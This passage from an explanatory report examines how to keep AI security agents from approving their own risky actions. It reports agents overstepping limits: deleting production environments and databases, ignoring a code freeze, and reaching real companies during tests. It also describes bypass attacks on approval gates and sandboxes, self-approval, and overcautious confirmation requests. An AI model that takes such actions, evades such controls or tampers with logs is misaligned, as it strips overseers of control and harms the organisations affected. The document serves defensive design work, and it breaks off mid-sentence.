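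A third case involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro, though Amazon disputes the usual description of it. The *Financial Times* reported that part of Amazon's cloud service was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a wire report of the newspaper's account carried by WIXX. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

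Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it.

The two accounts disagree more about blame than about access. The *Financial Times* report, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for the changes. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage. That makes the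 missing approval more important, whether or not the agent also made a poor choice.

Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. If the engineer who set the task also answers that request, one person still controls both the task and its approval. Requiring a second engineer's approval would have separated the two, and would probably have stopped the change if the request had clearly shown that the plan was to delete the environment. A role with narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if both engineers had missed the planned deletion.

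### No documented case of a defensive agent causing the harm

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent causing serious harm while defending its own organisation, for example by isolating the wrong servers. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few organisations let them act without approval, and those that do have little reason to publicise a mistake. An outage caused by a security agent could also look like any other outage to outsiders.

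The closest cases come from security tests in which the agents played attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment. In August, Meta was investigating how one of its models had broken into another company during a test (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test*). In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had accessed three real companies during an evaluation (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Says Gemini Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

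These were mainly failures of containment. Centers (2026) reported in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that Irregular, a company that builds imitation networks for such tests, had left some of them connected to the real internet. An approver that believed the targets were imitations might have allowed every command. Having someone other than the builder check the network's connections before the test would have been more useful.

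*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October for handling incidents with rogue agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, so the agencies, at least, expect more such incidents.

The November 2026 outages at American banks, technology companies and government agencies might look like the missing case. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could safely repair them. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched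 patches to the banking outages and an outage at the NSA.

The published accounts describe people applying the patches, and the causes of the outages remain uncertain. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner called his assessment preliminary and that the NSA attributed its trouble to scheduled maintenance. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the company's 12 November outage to a different cause, a hidden Windows defect that emerged when maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

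A company can have a separate person approve every change and still get little protection when the workload is heavy. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed.

### Failures of approval and other failures

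The table separates approval failures from failures of rollout, backup or privilege. Approval fails when no independent party has to agree to an action, or when the approver allows something it should have stopped. The other failures determine how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it. The table's last two columns are judgements about events that did not happen, and they are least certain for PocketOS and Kiro, where there is little public evidence.

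| Case | Duties that one party held | Failure of approval | Failure of rollout, backup or privilege | Likely to have stopped it | Unlikely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | Choosing, copying and removing files | Nobody else had to agree | Privilege: too many administrators had wide access | A second administrator who understood each transfer | A log review after the documents had left |
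| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None, since a validator checked the engineers' file | The validator passed a faulty file | Rollout: the file reached millions of machines without adequate staging | A trial on real machines before release | A second copy of the validator |
| Replit, 2025 | Proposing, approving, executing and reporting | The agent could ignore the freeze | Privilege: a development agent could change production data | Separate credentials for production | A reviewer who relied on the agent's report |
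| Kiro, 2025 (disputed) | Setting the task and allowing the changes | No second person had to agree, according to employees | Privilege: the engineer's role was too broad | A second engineer who saw the planned deletion | Approval by the engineer who set the task |
| Stryker, 2026 | Requesting, approving and running wipes | Apparently, no second administrator had to agree | Privilege: administrative access apparently extended to devices worldwide | A second administrator's approval for wipes and role changes | Better protection for the logs |
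| PocketOS, 2026 | Proposing, approving and executing a deletion | The hosting service required no confirmation | Backup and privilege: one token could delete the data and its backups | Outside approval for deletions | A log review after the deletion |

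## Which defensive actions need approval first?

Whether a defensive action needs approval first depends on how easily someone can undo it, how many people and systems a mistake would affect, and how much damage an attacker could do during the wait.

### Reversibility, reach and urgency

Zeltser considers an action reversible if someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads. A help desk can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop within minutes, and its owner loses little work. Reconnecting a payment server may take no longer, but thousands of orders could fail in that time.

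Some actions are harder to undo than they seem. Killing a suspicious program erases its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what an intruder did. Restoring a quarantined file requires a saved copy, which the security software deletes after a set number of days.

The same command can vary widely in reach, which Zeltser calls blast radius. Isolating a receptionist's laptop inconveniences one person, while isolating the server that checks passwords could stop everyone from logging in. Reach also adds up across small actions. If the 2 a.m. agent isolates its 40 servers one by one on the assumption that someone stole the credential, and that assumption is wrong, all 40 isolations are mistakes. A limit on the agent's actions should therefore apply to the whole incident.

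Urgency, meaning the harm that waiting would cause, favours acting before approval, while wide reach and poor reversibility favour asking first. When an action is both urgent and hard to undo, a milder one can often limit the harm while the agent waits for approval. For example, an agent can isolate an infected laptop at once, then wait for approval to wipe it. The ratings below are rough judgements for a typical company.

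| Action | Time to undo | Reach of a mistake | Urgency during an attack | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | Minutes | One person | High | Act first |
| Turn off a firewall rule unused for 90 days | Minutes | Usually small | Low | Act first, and keep the old rule |
| Isolate 40 servers | Minutes to reconnect, longer to repair interrupted work | Wide | High | Isolate a few and ask about the rest |
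| Disable the main login service | Minutes to hours | Everyone | Sometimes high | Ask first |
| Wipe a laptop | Impossible without a backup | One person | Low after isolation | Ask first |

Security staff can't fill in such a table alone, because they may not know which interruptions the business can survive. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, wants an organisation's leaders to name the processes that nobody may interrupt and those where an agent may act immediately (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *Security teams can give AI more room to act*). In the second group, leaders would accept that perhaps 1–2% of the agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

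### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a table for recording these decisions. Each row covers one workflow, and an agent can have a different level of autonomy for each kind of action within it. SANS carries his short definitions of the five levels:

- **L0, Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **L1, Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
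- **L2, Supervised:** the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- **L3, Conditional:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **L4, Independent:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

The matrix sorts actions into Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. An action is a Write if the agent can undo every change in the same system with the authority it already has. If undoing even one change requires a backup or other saved copy, the action is a Delete. Isolating a machine is therefore a Write, and quarantining a file is a Delete.

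The matrix has six columns. This is Zeltser's sample row for isolating machines, turned on its side, with his invented values:

| Column | Entry for endpoint isolation |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolating machines after a detection |
| Autonomy by action class | Read at L4, Write at L2 |
| Accountable person | The manager of the security operations centre, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
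| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The AI could isolate a machine the business depends on, so each isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can reverse a mistake in minutes |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Two false isolations in a quarter keep Write at L2 or return it there; a quarter of accurate isolations is grounds for L3 |

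After promotion to L3, the agent could isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval if the detection was high-confidence. The agent in the 2 a.m. example would still need approval from the incident response lead because its targets are servers.

However, a quarter without mistakes can be weak evidence. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a one-in-five chance of getting 30 isolations in a row right. The accountable person also decides on promotion and may welcome fewer calls at night, so someone else should count the false isolations.

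Every row has an expiry date, after which any action at L3 or L4 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. A significant change of model should also reopen the decision, because the agent's track record comes from the old model. Enforcement may be the hardest part. Zeltser notes that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run, and he advises lowering the agent's autonomy to a level the organisation can enforce.

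### Weighing mistakes against delay

A simple cost comparison can help choose between acting and asking. It needs seven estimates:

- *q* is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong.
- *r* is the share of those wrong proposals that the approver catches.
- *W* is the cost of carrying out a wrong action.
- *d* is the delay for approval, in minutes.
- *h* is the loss per minute when a right action has to wait.
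- *f* is the false denial rate, the share of right actions that the approver refuses.
- *m* is the cost of blocking a right action.

Acting at once costs *q·W* per proposal on average. Asking first reduces this to *q·(1 − r)·W*, the cost of the mistakes that the approver misses, but adds *(1 − q)·(d·h + f·m)* for delaying every right action and blocking some of them. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

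*q·r·W > (1 − q)·(d·h + f·m)*

The left side is the expected harm avoided when the approver catches mistakes. The right side is the expected harm from holding up correct actions. Both cases below use invented figures, with *q* = 2%, *r* = 80%, *d* = 10 minutes and *f* = 5%.

| | Isolate a laptop | Disable the main login service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action, *W* | $500 | $2 million |
| Loss per minute of delay, *h* | $50 | $1,000 |
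| Cost of blocking a right action, *m* | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving from asking | $8 | $32,000 |
| Cost of asking | $588 | $14,700 |
| Decision | Act first | Ask first |

With the other figures unchanged, asking first about the laptop would be better only if the agent were wrong at least 60% of the time. The result for the login service could change more easily. Acting first would become the better choice if approval took more than about 28 minutes, or if the approver caught fewer than about 37% of wrong proposals. The organisation should therefore measure its own approver's accuracy before relying on the assumed 80%.

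Applied literally, the rule favors acting without approval when the approver is slow or careless. A company in that position should instead improve the approver or find a smaller action, such as disabling only the accounts the intruder is using. The rule also compares average costs, but a company that a $2 million mistake would bankrupt should ask first even if acting without approval is slightly cheaper on average.

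*q* is the easiest value to misestimate badly, because an attacker can deliberately raise it. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary work may be wrong far more often when someone plants misleading text in its logs. Where an agent reads untrusted content, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for any class of action whose mistakes would be harmful or hard to reverse. If the organisation needs a higher level, it should set tighter limits on what the agent can reach or change. This advice applies to most security agents, because they read some text written by outsiders.

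### How much time attackers leave

Advocates of acting without approval argue that waiting does more harm than most organisations realise. Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference in March that keeping a person in the loop is often "just too slow" against attacks by AI agents (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). Aubley (2026) makes a similar case in *Autonomous AI Defense* for letting AI investigate and repair problems without waiting for a person at every step. Google Cloud sells security products, and Aubley runs Sevii, which sells the kind of autonomous defence he recommends.

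Recent attacks give their argument some support. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attack that CrowdStrike traced at an Argentine healthcare organisation. When security controls blocked the attacking AI agent, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords) from the server that controls logins.

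Other measurements leave defenders more time:

| Source | What it measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average time for criminals to reach a second machine, 2025 | 29 minutes |
| KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) | Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions, 2025 | 72 minutes, down from 285 |
| Sophos (2026) | Time to reach the server that manages accounts, across a set of 661 cases | 3.4 hours |
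| Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* | One breach of a company network with help from AI agents | Under 10 hours |

A ten-minute approval would use only about a seventh of the 72 minutes. But all these times run from the start of the intrusion, which the security team may not notice immediately. The Sophos cases also ended in October 2025, before the Argentine attack, so they probably understate the speed of current attacks.

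Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this kind of hand-off occurred in only 9% of the investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The 22-second median also doesn't show how soon the second group did any damage.

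Slow detection often delays a response far more than approval does. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A ten-minute approval can account for almost none of the 241-day average head start that Aubley complains defenders give attackers. Removing approval matters most when the agent detects an attack early and the attacker is moving quickly.

Approval delays also matter more outside business hours, when an approver may take much longer than ten minutes to answer. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, which locks up data for payment, during those hours. An organisation can pay for approvers who respond faster at those times or let the agent take more of the reversible actions without approval.

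The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Aubley would still have people approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. On the other side, SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* warns against mistaking automation for safety, but that warning doesn't rule out letting an agent isolate one laptop. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) describes security leaders who also want AI in defence, with human oversight of high-risk actions.

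### Emergency access

Sometimes an action needs approval but nobody can give it, perhaps because the attack has disabled the approval system. Emergency access lets a party act without prior approval, on condition that the system records the action and someone reviews it afterwards. If an agent can declare the emergency itself, it can avoid approval whenever it likes, so software outside the agent should control access. For the 2 a.m. agent, the process might work as follows:

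1. The software confirms that a second sensor supports the alert and that the approver has not answered within five minutes.
2. It allows the agent to isolate up to five servers, using a credential that expires after 30 minutes, and alerts the on-call staff.
3. When the 30 minutes end, the software reconnects the servers unless a person has confirmed the isolation.
4. Someone who neither runs nor maintains the agent reviews the case the next working day. The agent gets no further emergency access until the review is complete.

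Automatic rollback limits the harm from a false alarm, but it can also reconnect a real intruder who has waited for it. The organisation should therefore choose a default for each system. A hospital might reconnect a patient-records server after 30 minutes but keep an office laptop offline until morning. The organisation should also rehearse the rollback. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* reports a poll in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

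Emergency access tends to become routine because it is faster than asking for approval and almost any incident can seem urgent. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital where staff could override the normal limits on patient records. Staff did so too often for the overrides to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was impractical.

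An agent could fill such a log much faster than hospital staff could. A weekly cap on emergency actions would keep the reviews manageable, and reaching the cap would suggest that normal approval is too slow or that some actions should not need it. Reviewers also need complete records, but in a survey of 1,100 decision-makers by the security company Illumio, only 49% said they could fully see and audit every action by an AI agent (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

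### Powers that no single agent should hold

Some powers should stay out of any single agent's hands whatever the cost comparison says, because an agent could use them to invalidate the comparison itself:

- **Its own permissions.** An agent that can extend its access can cause damage far beyond the estimated cost of a mistake.
- **The policy.** An agent that can edit the rules can remove the need for approval.
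- **The approver's settings.** An agent that can change the approver's instructions, model or thresholds can stop it from catching mistakes.
- **The logs.** An agent that can alter or delete records can hide its errors, so nobody can estimate how often it is wrong.
- **The backups.** An agent that can delete backups can make a recoverable mistake permanent.

An agent may still propose such changes and add log entries, but it should not be able to make the changes alone, even through emergency access. For example, if an attacker has compromised the approver, people should repair the approver.

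Reversibility is a poor guide to whether these powers need approval first. Under Zeltser's test, granting a permission is a Write because the agent can remove it in the same system. He acknowledges that removing the permission does not undo what someone did with it before then. An agent could give itself access to the backups for one minute, delete them, and then restore its original permissions.

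Attackers already seek some of the powers that a defensive agent may hold. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted backup systems and identity services so that victims could not recover without paying. He recommends keeping backups outside the company's main account system, in storage that does not allow changes. An intruder who took over a defensive agent could not then destroy those backups.

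## How is an agent prevented from approving its own request?

Instructing an agent to get approval before it does anything dangerous may not stop it from proceeding without approval. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same instruction to require explicit approval for dangerous actions, then had each model judge each of 150 proposed operations five times. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get a forbidden operation past a check.

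These percentages count the answer "ask" as permission, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that answered "ask" had followed its instruction, so the 78.1% overstates how often the models chose to run something dangerous outright. It describes what could happen if an agent were able to approve its own requests.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright and took the words "please execute this" as authorisation. The other two were overcautious, with Claude Opus 5 asking for confirmation in 28% of harmless calls and the DeepSeek model in 63%. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, five runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, so an agent that gets a refusal could repeat the request until the answer changes.

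More careful wording might improve these results, but a reliable rule against self-approval has to work even when the model doesn't follow it, as when the Replit agent violated its code freeze.

### Following one request

Jing's alternative assigns the four duties of a defensive response to separate components that sit between the model and the operating system. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to approve it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor audits it. The policy gate is ordinary software with 17 rules, and the agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the record.

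The planner can submit a command as text or fill in a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the operation, the full file path and any other details. Typed requests are easier to check because the gate only has to compare each field with its rules. There are many ways to write the same command as text, so a rule that searches for forbidden text may miss some.

Suppose the 2 a.m. agent finds a malicious program on a payroll server and writes a short script to delete it. In a system like Jing's, the request would go through these steps:

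1. The planner saves the script and submits a typed request to run it on the payroll server.
2. The gate calculates the script's digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file. Its rules require a person's approval for deletions, so it returns "ask".
3. The on-call analyst reads the script and approves it, and the gate records an approval containing the digest. If the analyst had not answered in time, the gate would have recorded a refusal.
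4. The executor calculates the digest again and compares it with the one in the approval. They match, so the executor marks the approval as used and runs the script in a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a program can read, write or reach.
5. The auditor later looks for actions that lack an approval and for requests that nobody closed.

The model can directly influence only the first step. It can write a misleading script, and the analyst might miss the problem, but the model cannot issue the approval.

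### One approval for one exact action

After the analyst approves the script, an intruder might edit it so that it deletes the payroll records instead. The request and the file's name and location would stay the same, so an approval for "the script at this location" would still apply. If the approval were for the exact bytes, the executor would find a different digest and refuse to run the file.

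An early version of Jing's software had this weakness because it checked the digest of the request but not of the file. In a test with a decoy, two of seven kinds of change made after approval led to the decoy being deleted. Once the software checked the file itself, none of the seven led to a deletion. In a larger set of 31 attacks on the approval process, adding the executor's check raised the number blocked from 19 to 28, leaving three unblocked.

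An approval must also work only once, because the same action can be right at one time and wrong later. For example, isolating a server may be correct during an attack, but if the agent reuses that approval after the team has cleaned and reconnected the server, it causes an outage. Another early version of the software allowed reuse and blocked only 77.8% of attempts. Single-use approvals raised this to 100%.

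In the corrected version, the executor itself records that it has used an approval, because a separate program could fail to do so and leave the approval valid. A crash may waste the approval if the executor records the use before acting, or leave it usable a second time if the executor records the use afterwards. For most privileged actions, recording first is better because asking the analyst again does less harm than letting an approval be used twice.

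A digest protects only the content it covers. If an approved script runs a second file or downloads instructions, someone could change those without changing the script's digest. Some defensive actions, such as isolating servers through a vendor's console, involve no script. For these, the approval should cover the whole request, including the exact list of machines, because an approval to "isolate the affected servers" would let the agent decide which servers those are. Even an unchanged request can become wrong if the facts change between approval and action.

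### What each layer stopped

Jing tested eight versions of the system, from no gate to the full design, on 313 constructed cases. The cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the rules, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The attack success rates below cover only the 117 bypass attempts that could have run.

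| Version | Attack success | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Here too, "ask" counts as permission, so an attentive human approver might have stopped some of the attacks that appear as successes.

The last two rows show that adding the sandbox to an otherwise identical system reduced attack success by 23 percentage points, a larger drop than the rest of the full design achieved over the simple gate. This is probably because the gate evaluates a description of an action, while the sandbox limits the file operation itself, however the attacker words the command. An organisation that installed the gate without the sandbox would get much less protection than the 7.7% suggests.

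That 7.7% comes mostly from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 produced a result that could count towards a success rate, and five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed were all different from the five that did.

Running the same attacks with the real sandbox on and off gives better evidence. When Jing did this, 45 of 88 attacks succeeded only with it off, and none succeeded only with it on. However, one attack deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area even with the sandbox on. The simulation treated any sandbox that blocks writing to a location as also blocking deletion there, but the real one did not always do so. Security teams should test deletion separately, since attackers have good reason to delete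 logs and backups.

The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The gate allowed all 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox blocked six of them because its permitted area was smaller than the gate's. Making the two areas match might prevent many of these denials. Refusing one ordinary task in nine would be a serious problem for a security team, because a refusal can leave an intruder in place.

A company shouldn't treat the headline figure of 7.7% as the chance that any dangerous action will get through, because other results are less reassuring. Jing reports a 23.0% "false allow" rate for the version with the sandbox, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. The system refused to act in 87.5% of the cases with a deliberate fault, but not in the other four.

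One author designed the system, wrote the cases and ran the tests on a single Windows machine. The cases involve files and commands and don't try to reproduce a security team's work, so the percentages may be quite different for disabling accounts or isolating servers. The study also excludes colluding agents. Jing cites a warning from the risk company Kovrr that agents can get around segregation of duties by routing approvals through one another, but none of the 313 cases tests this.

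### Defects that design review missed

Testing uncovered four defects that design review had missed. One let an attacker change a file after approval, and another let an attacker reuse an approval. A third was a programming error that made the software fail on two kinds of request. The software treated each failure as a refusal, so the error made the system look stricter.

The remaining defect caused the log to lose records when several programs wrote to it at once. With two writers, 9.66% of records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this with a lock that lets only one program write at a time, which reduced the losses to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

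The log was complete in the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time, so a security team that tested one agent and then deployed eight could lose almost a third of its records without warning. Testing with a realistic number of agents would reveal the loss, as would trying to reuse an approval or change an approved file, with a decoy as the target.

Such tests need care. During a run with the sandbox off, two of Jing's attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after each case detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

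### L3M: separating writing from running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system from Amazon. The system, also called L3M, is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

In L3M, one party writes a program, a gate approves its exact bytes, and another party runs the program but cannot change it. This adapts a protection that operating systems apply to memory, where a region may be writable or executable but not both, so an attacker who writes code there cannot run it.

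In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, and only a person can approve it. After approval, L3M stores a digest of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, so a change to any of them withdraws the approval. The model can't add its own arguments when the file runs.

Unlike Jing's approvals, this one remains valid until the content changes. That suits a software build, which a team may repeat many times a day, but it would work much less well for isolating a server, because the same request can become harmful by the next morning.

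L3M can also split the work between two agents. The builder can edit and compile source code but can't run the finished program. The runner receives that program with its digest but can't alter it, has no network access, and can write only to one new folder. If hidden instructions take over the builder, the malicious program it produces does nothing until someone hands it to the runner. But compiling can itself execute code, so the builder needs its own sandbox.

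A security team could apply the Clark–Wilson restriction to its playbooks by having one agent write them and another run the approved versions, while neither agent certifies them.

L3M also prevents agents from expanding their own rights. An agent can give rights to the agents it creates but never to itself, and a new agent can have only rights that its creator has. An agent that can't approve a firewall change therefore can't create a helper that can. This doesn't stop two agents that already have approval rights from approving each other's requests.

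### What L3M proves and what it costs

Eisenach and colleagues proved properties of individual checks in the software that actually runs, including that no agent can grant itself rights, whatever set of grants agents write. They have not proved that all the checks together will confine a malicious program, and they say no theorem covers a whole session. The proofs also rely on trusted components, including the Linux kernel and the person who sets the first agent's rights.

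A change to L3M that breaks a proved property will not compile unless it also rewrites the property. So if an agent works on L3M's own code, someone else has to control the properties the code must satisfy.

The developers used 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench to measure how much the restrictions reduced useful work. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each task in every configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts |
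|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or limited tools | 27.0% |

The strictest version achieved about two-thirds as much as L3M did with a shell. The gap between L3M and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is harder to interpret, because Claude Code's shell could reach the network and L3M's developers had not yet tuned it. The experiment included no attacks, so it measures how much the restrictions reduce performance but provides no further evidence that they work.

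L3M can also have a second model, which has no tools, review risky calls. Reviewing shell calls added a median of 8.6 seconds each and increased the total number of model calls by about 85%, with no clear effect on the success rate. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. This is much faster than waiting for a person, who might need ten minutes, but the speed is useful only if AI approvers judge well. Eisenach and colleagues treat the reviewer as extra protection and rely on limited access to contain an agent.

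### Knowing who is asking and who is approving

Software can block self-approval only if it can detect that the requester and the approver are the same party. The code-hosting platform GitHub applies this to changes written by Copilot, its AI coding agent. If a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval doesn't count, so someone else must also approve. The rule treats the person and the agent as one party. This safeguard was reportedly missing in the Kiro case.

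The distinction is less clear when Copilot is also the reviewer. In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent (GitHub, 2026). Days later, it added a setting that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and new edits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. An organisation that uses both features should check whether one copy of Copilot can give the required approval for another copy's work.

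Separate accounts at least make such a check possible. If two agents share a secret key, the log can't show which one acted, and anyone who steals the key can pose as either. Microsoft also advises organisations to practise disabling agents, because a shutdown is incomplete if the agent's existing credentials still work.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that holds a powerful credential can ignore the approval process and contact the target system directly. A reference design from Microsoft has agents call a central authorisation service, which can allow an action, deny it or require approval before any tool runs. This stops a compromised agent only if the tools reject calls that the service has not authorised.

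The usual solution is to give the credentials only to the executor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an original design for the company's hosted agents in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its environment. Anthropic therefore moved the credentials for custom tools into a vault outside the sandbox. Claude now sends tool requests to a proxy, which fetches the credential and makes the call.

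GitHub applies a similar split to agents that maintain software projects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that can read a project but holds no secrets and cannot change anything directly. After the agent finishes, fixed checks filter its proposed changes by type, number and content. An administrator can, for example, limit the agent to three proposed code changes per run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, separate jobs with their own permissions then carry out the accepted requests.

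An administrator can configure some of these jobs to merge code automatically, in which case the fixed checks may be the only approval step. Those checks can enforce a limit of three changes, but they can't test whether the changes are sensible.

Hiding a credential from the agent does not limit what the agent can request through the proxy. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that hides the credential and also ties each use of it to one approved operation. The requester proposes the exact operation. The authoriser, usually a person, signs a fresh grant for it. The custodian, which holds the credential in encrypted form, checks the grant, performs the operation and returns only the result to the requester.

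Yu and colleagues found two common gaps in existing designs. Credential stores and proxies often kept secrets away from the agent but did not tie approvals to particular operations. Other schemes recorded who had authorised an agent but still gave it a reusable token. SUDP closes both gaps and adds less than a millisecond of processing per call, not counting the time the authoriser takes to decide. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works could still steal the secret, unless the custodian runs on specially protected hardware.

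Short-lived credentials help but do not replace this kind of approval. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a token that expired after 30 minutes would not have stopped it. Expiry is more useful against theft, because a stolen credential soon stops working. Expiry also fails if a system checks permissions only once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that relies on permissions checked at start-up, which lets an attacker misuse account tools that should have required a new check for every request.

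Concentrating credentials in the executor makes it an attractive target, so it should be a small, ordinary program that accepts only typed requests and never interprets text from logs or emails. If a language model ran the executor, a prompt injection could reach the component with the most power.

### Records the agent cannot alter

The same separation must also apply to the log. In L3M, only the harness writes an agent's log, and it saves the record of an action before the action begins. After a crash, an investigator may not know whether an isolation finished but can see that the agent started it. Anthropic also keeps its agents' session logs outside the sandbox, mainly so an interrupted agent can resume.

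GitHub records activity at several boundaries around the agent. The firewall logs network connections, a proxy logs model calls, and another component logs tool use. An auditor can compare these records with the agent's own report of what it did.

Microsoft says an investigator needs the agent's identity, its role and access limits, the resource, the action, the time, and any person the agent was acting for. A shared reference number should connect the original request to each later step. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's responses is useless for an investigation. If a separate party approves actions, the log should also include the approver's identity and the digest of what was approved.

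A log that the agent can't alter may still have gaps, as Jing's lost records show. Numbering the entries in order would make missing ones easier to notice. An auditor can also compare the log with the security tools' own records. An isolation that appears only in a tool's records either bypassed the executor or went missing from the log. Jing also recommends counting damaged entries, because the software skipped them without reporting it when it read the log.

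Searching for an approval takes longer as the log grows. In Jing's system, finding the oldest approval in a log of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, and a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that size within a month or two. Improvements cut that time to 228 milliseconds, and cut the time to find a recent approval from 164 milliseconds to less than one. An attacker could still slow the system by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. If the approver signed an expiry date as part of each approval, the executor could reject expired approvals without searching the log.

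All these protections depend on where the log is stored. L3M lets a person give an agent unrestricted access to its host machine, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could reach the records of its own rights. Copying each entry to a separate system run by a different administrator would preserve the evidence even if the agent or an intruder took control of the host.

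## How well do AI models and people judge proposed actions?

Software can make an agent wait for approval and limit it to the exact action approved, but this helps only if the approver judges well. Most of the evidence comes from coding tools, where AI companies have begun to replace the human approver with a second model. The two largest deployments are OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode.

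### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands. Anything else, such as most network requests, needs the user's approval. Auto-review, released in April 2026, hands that decision to another agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how it works:

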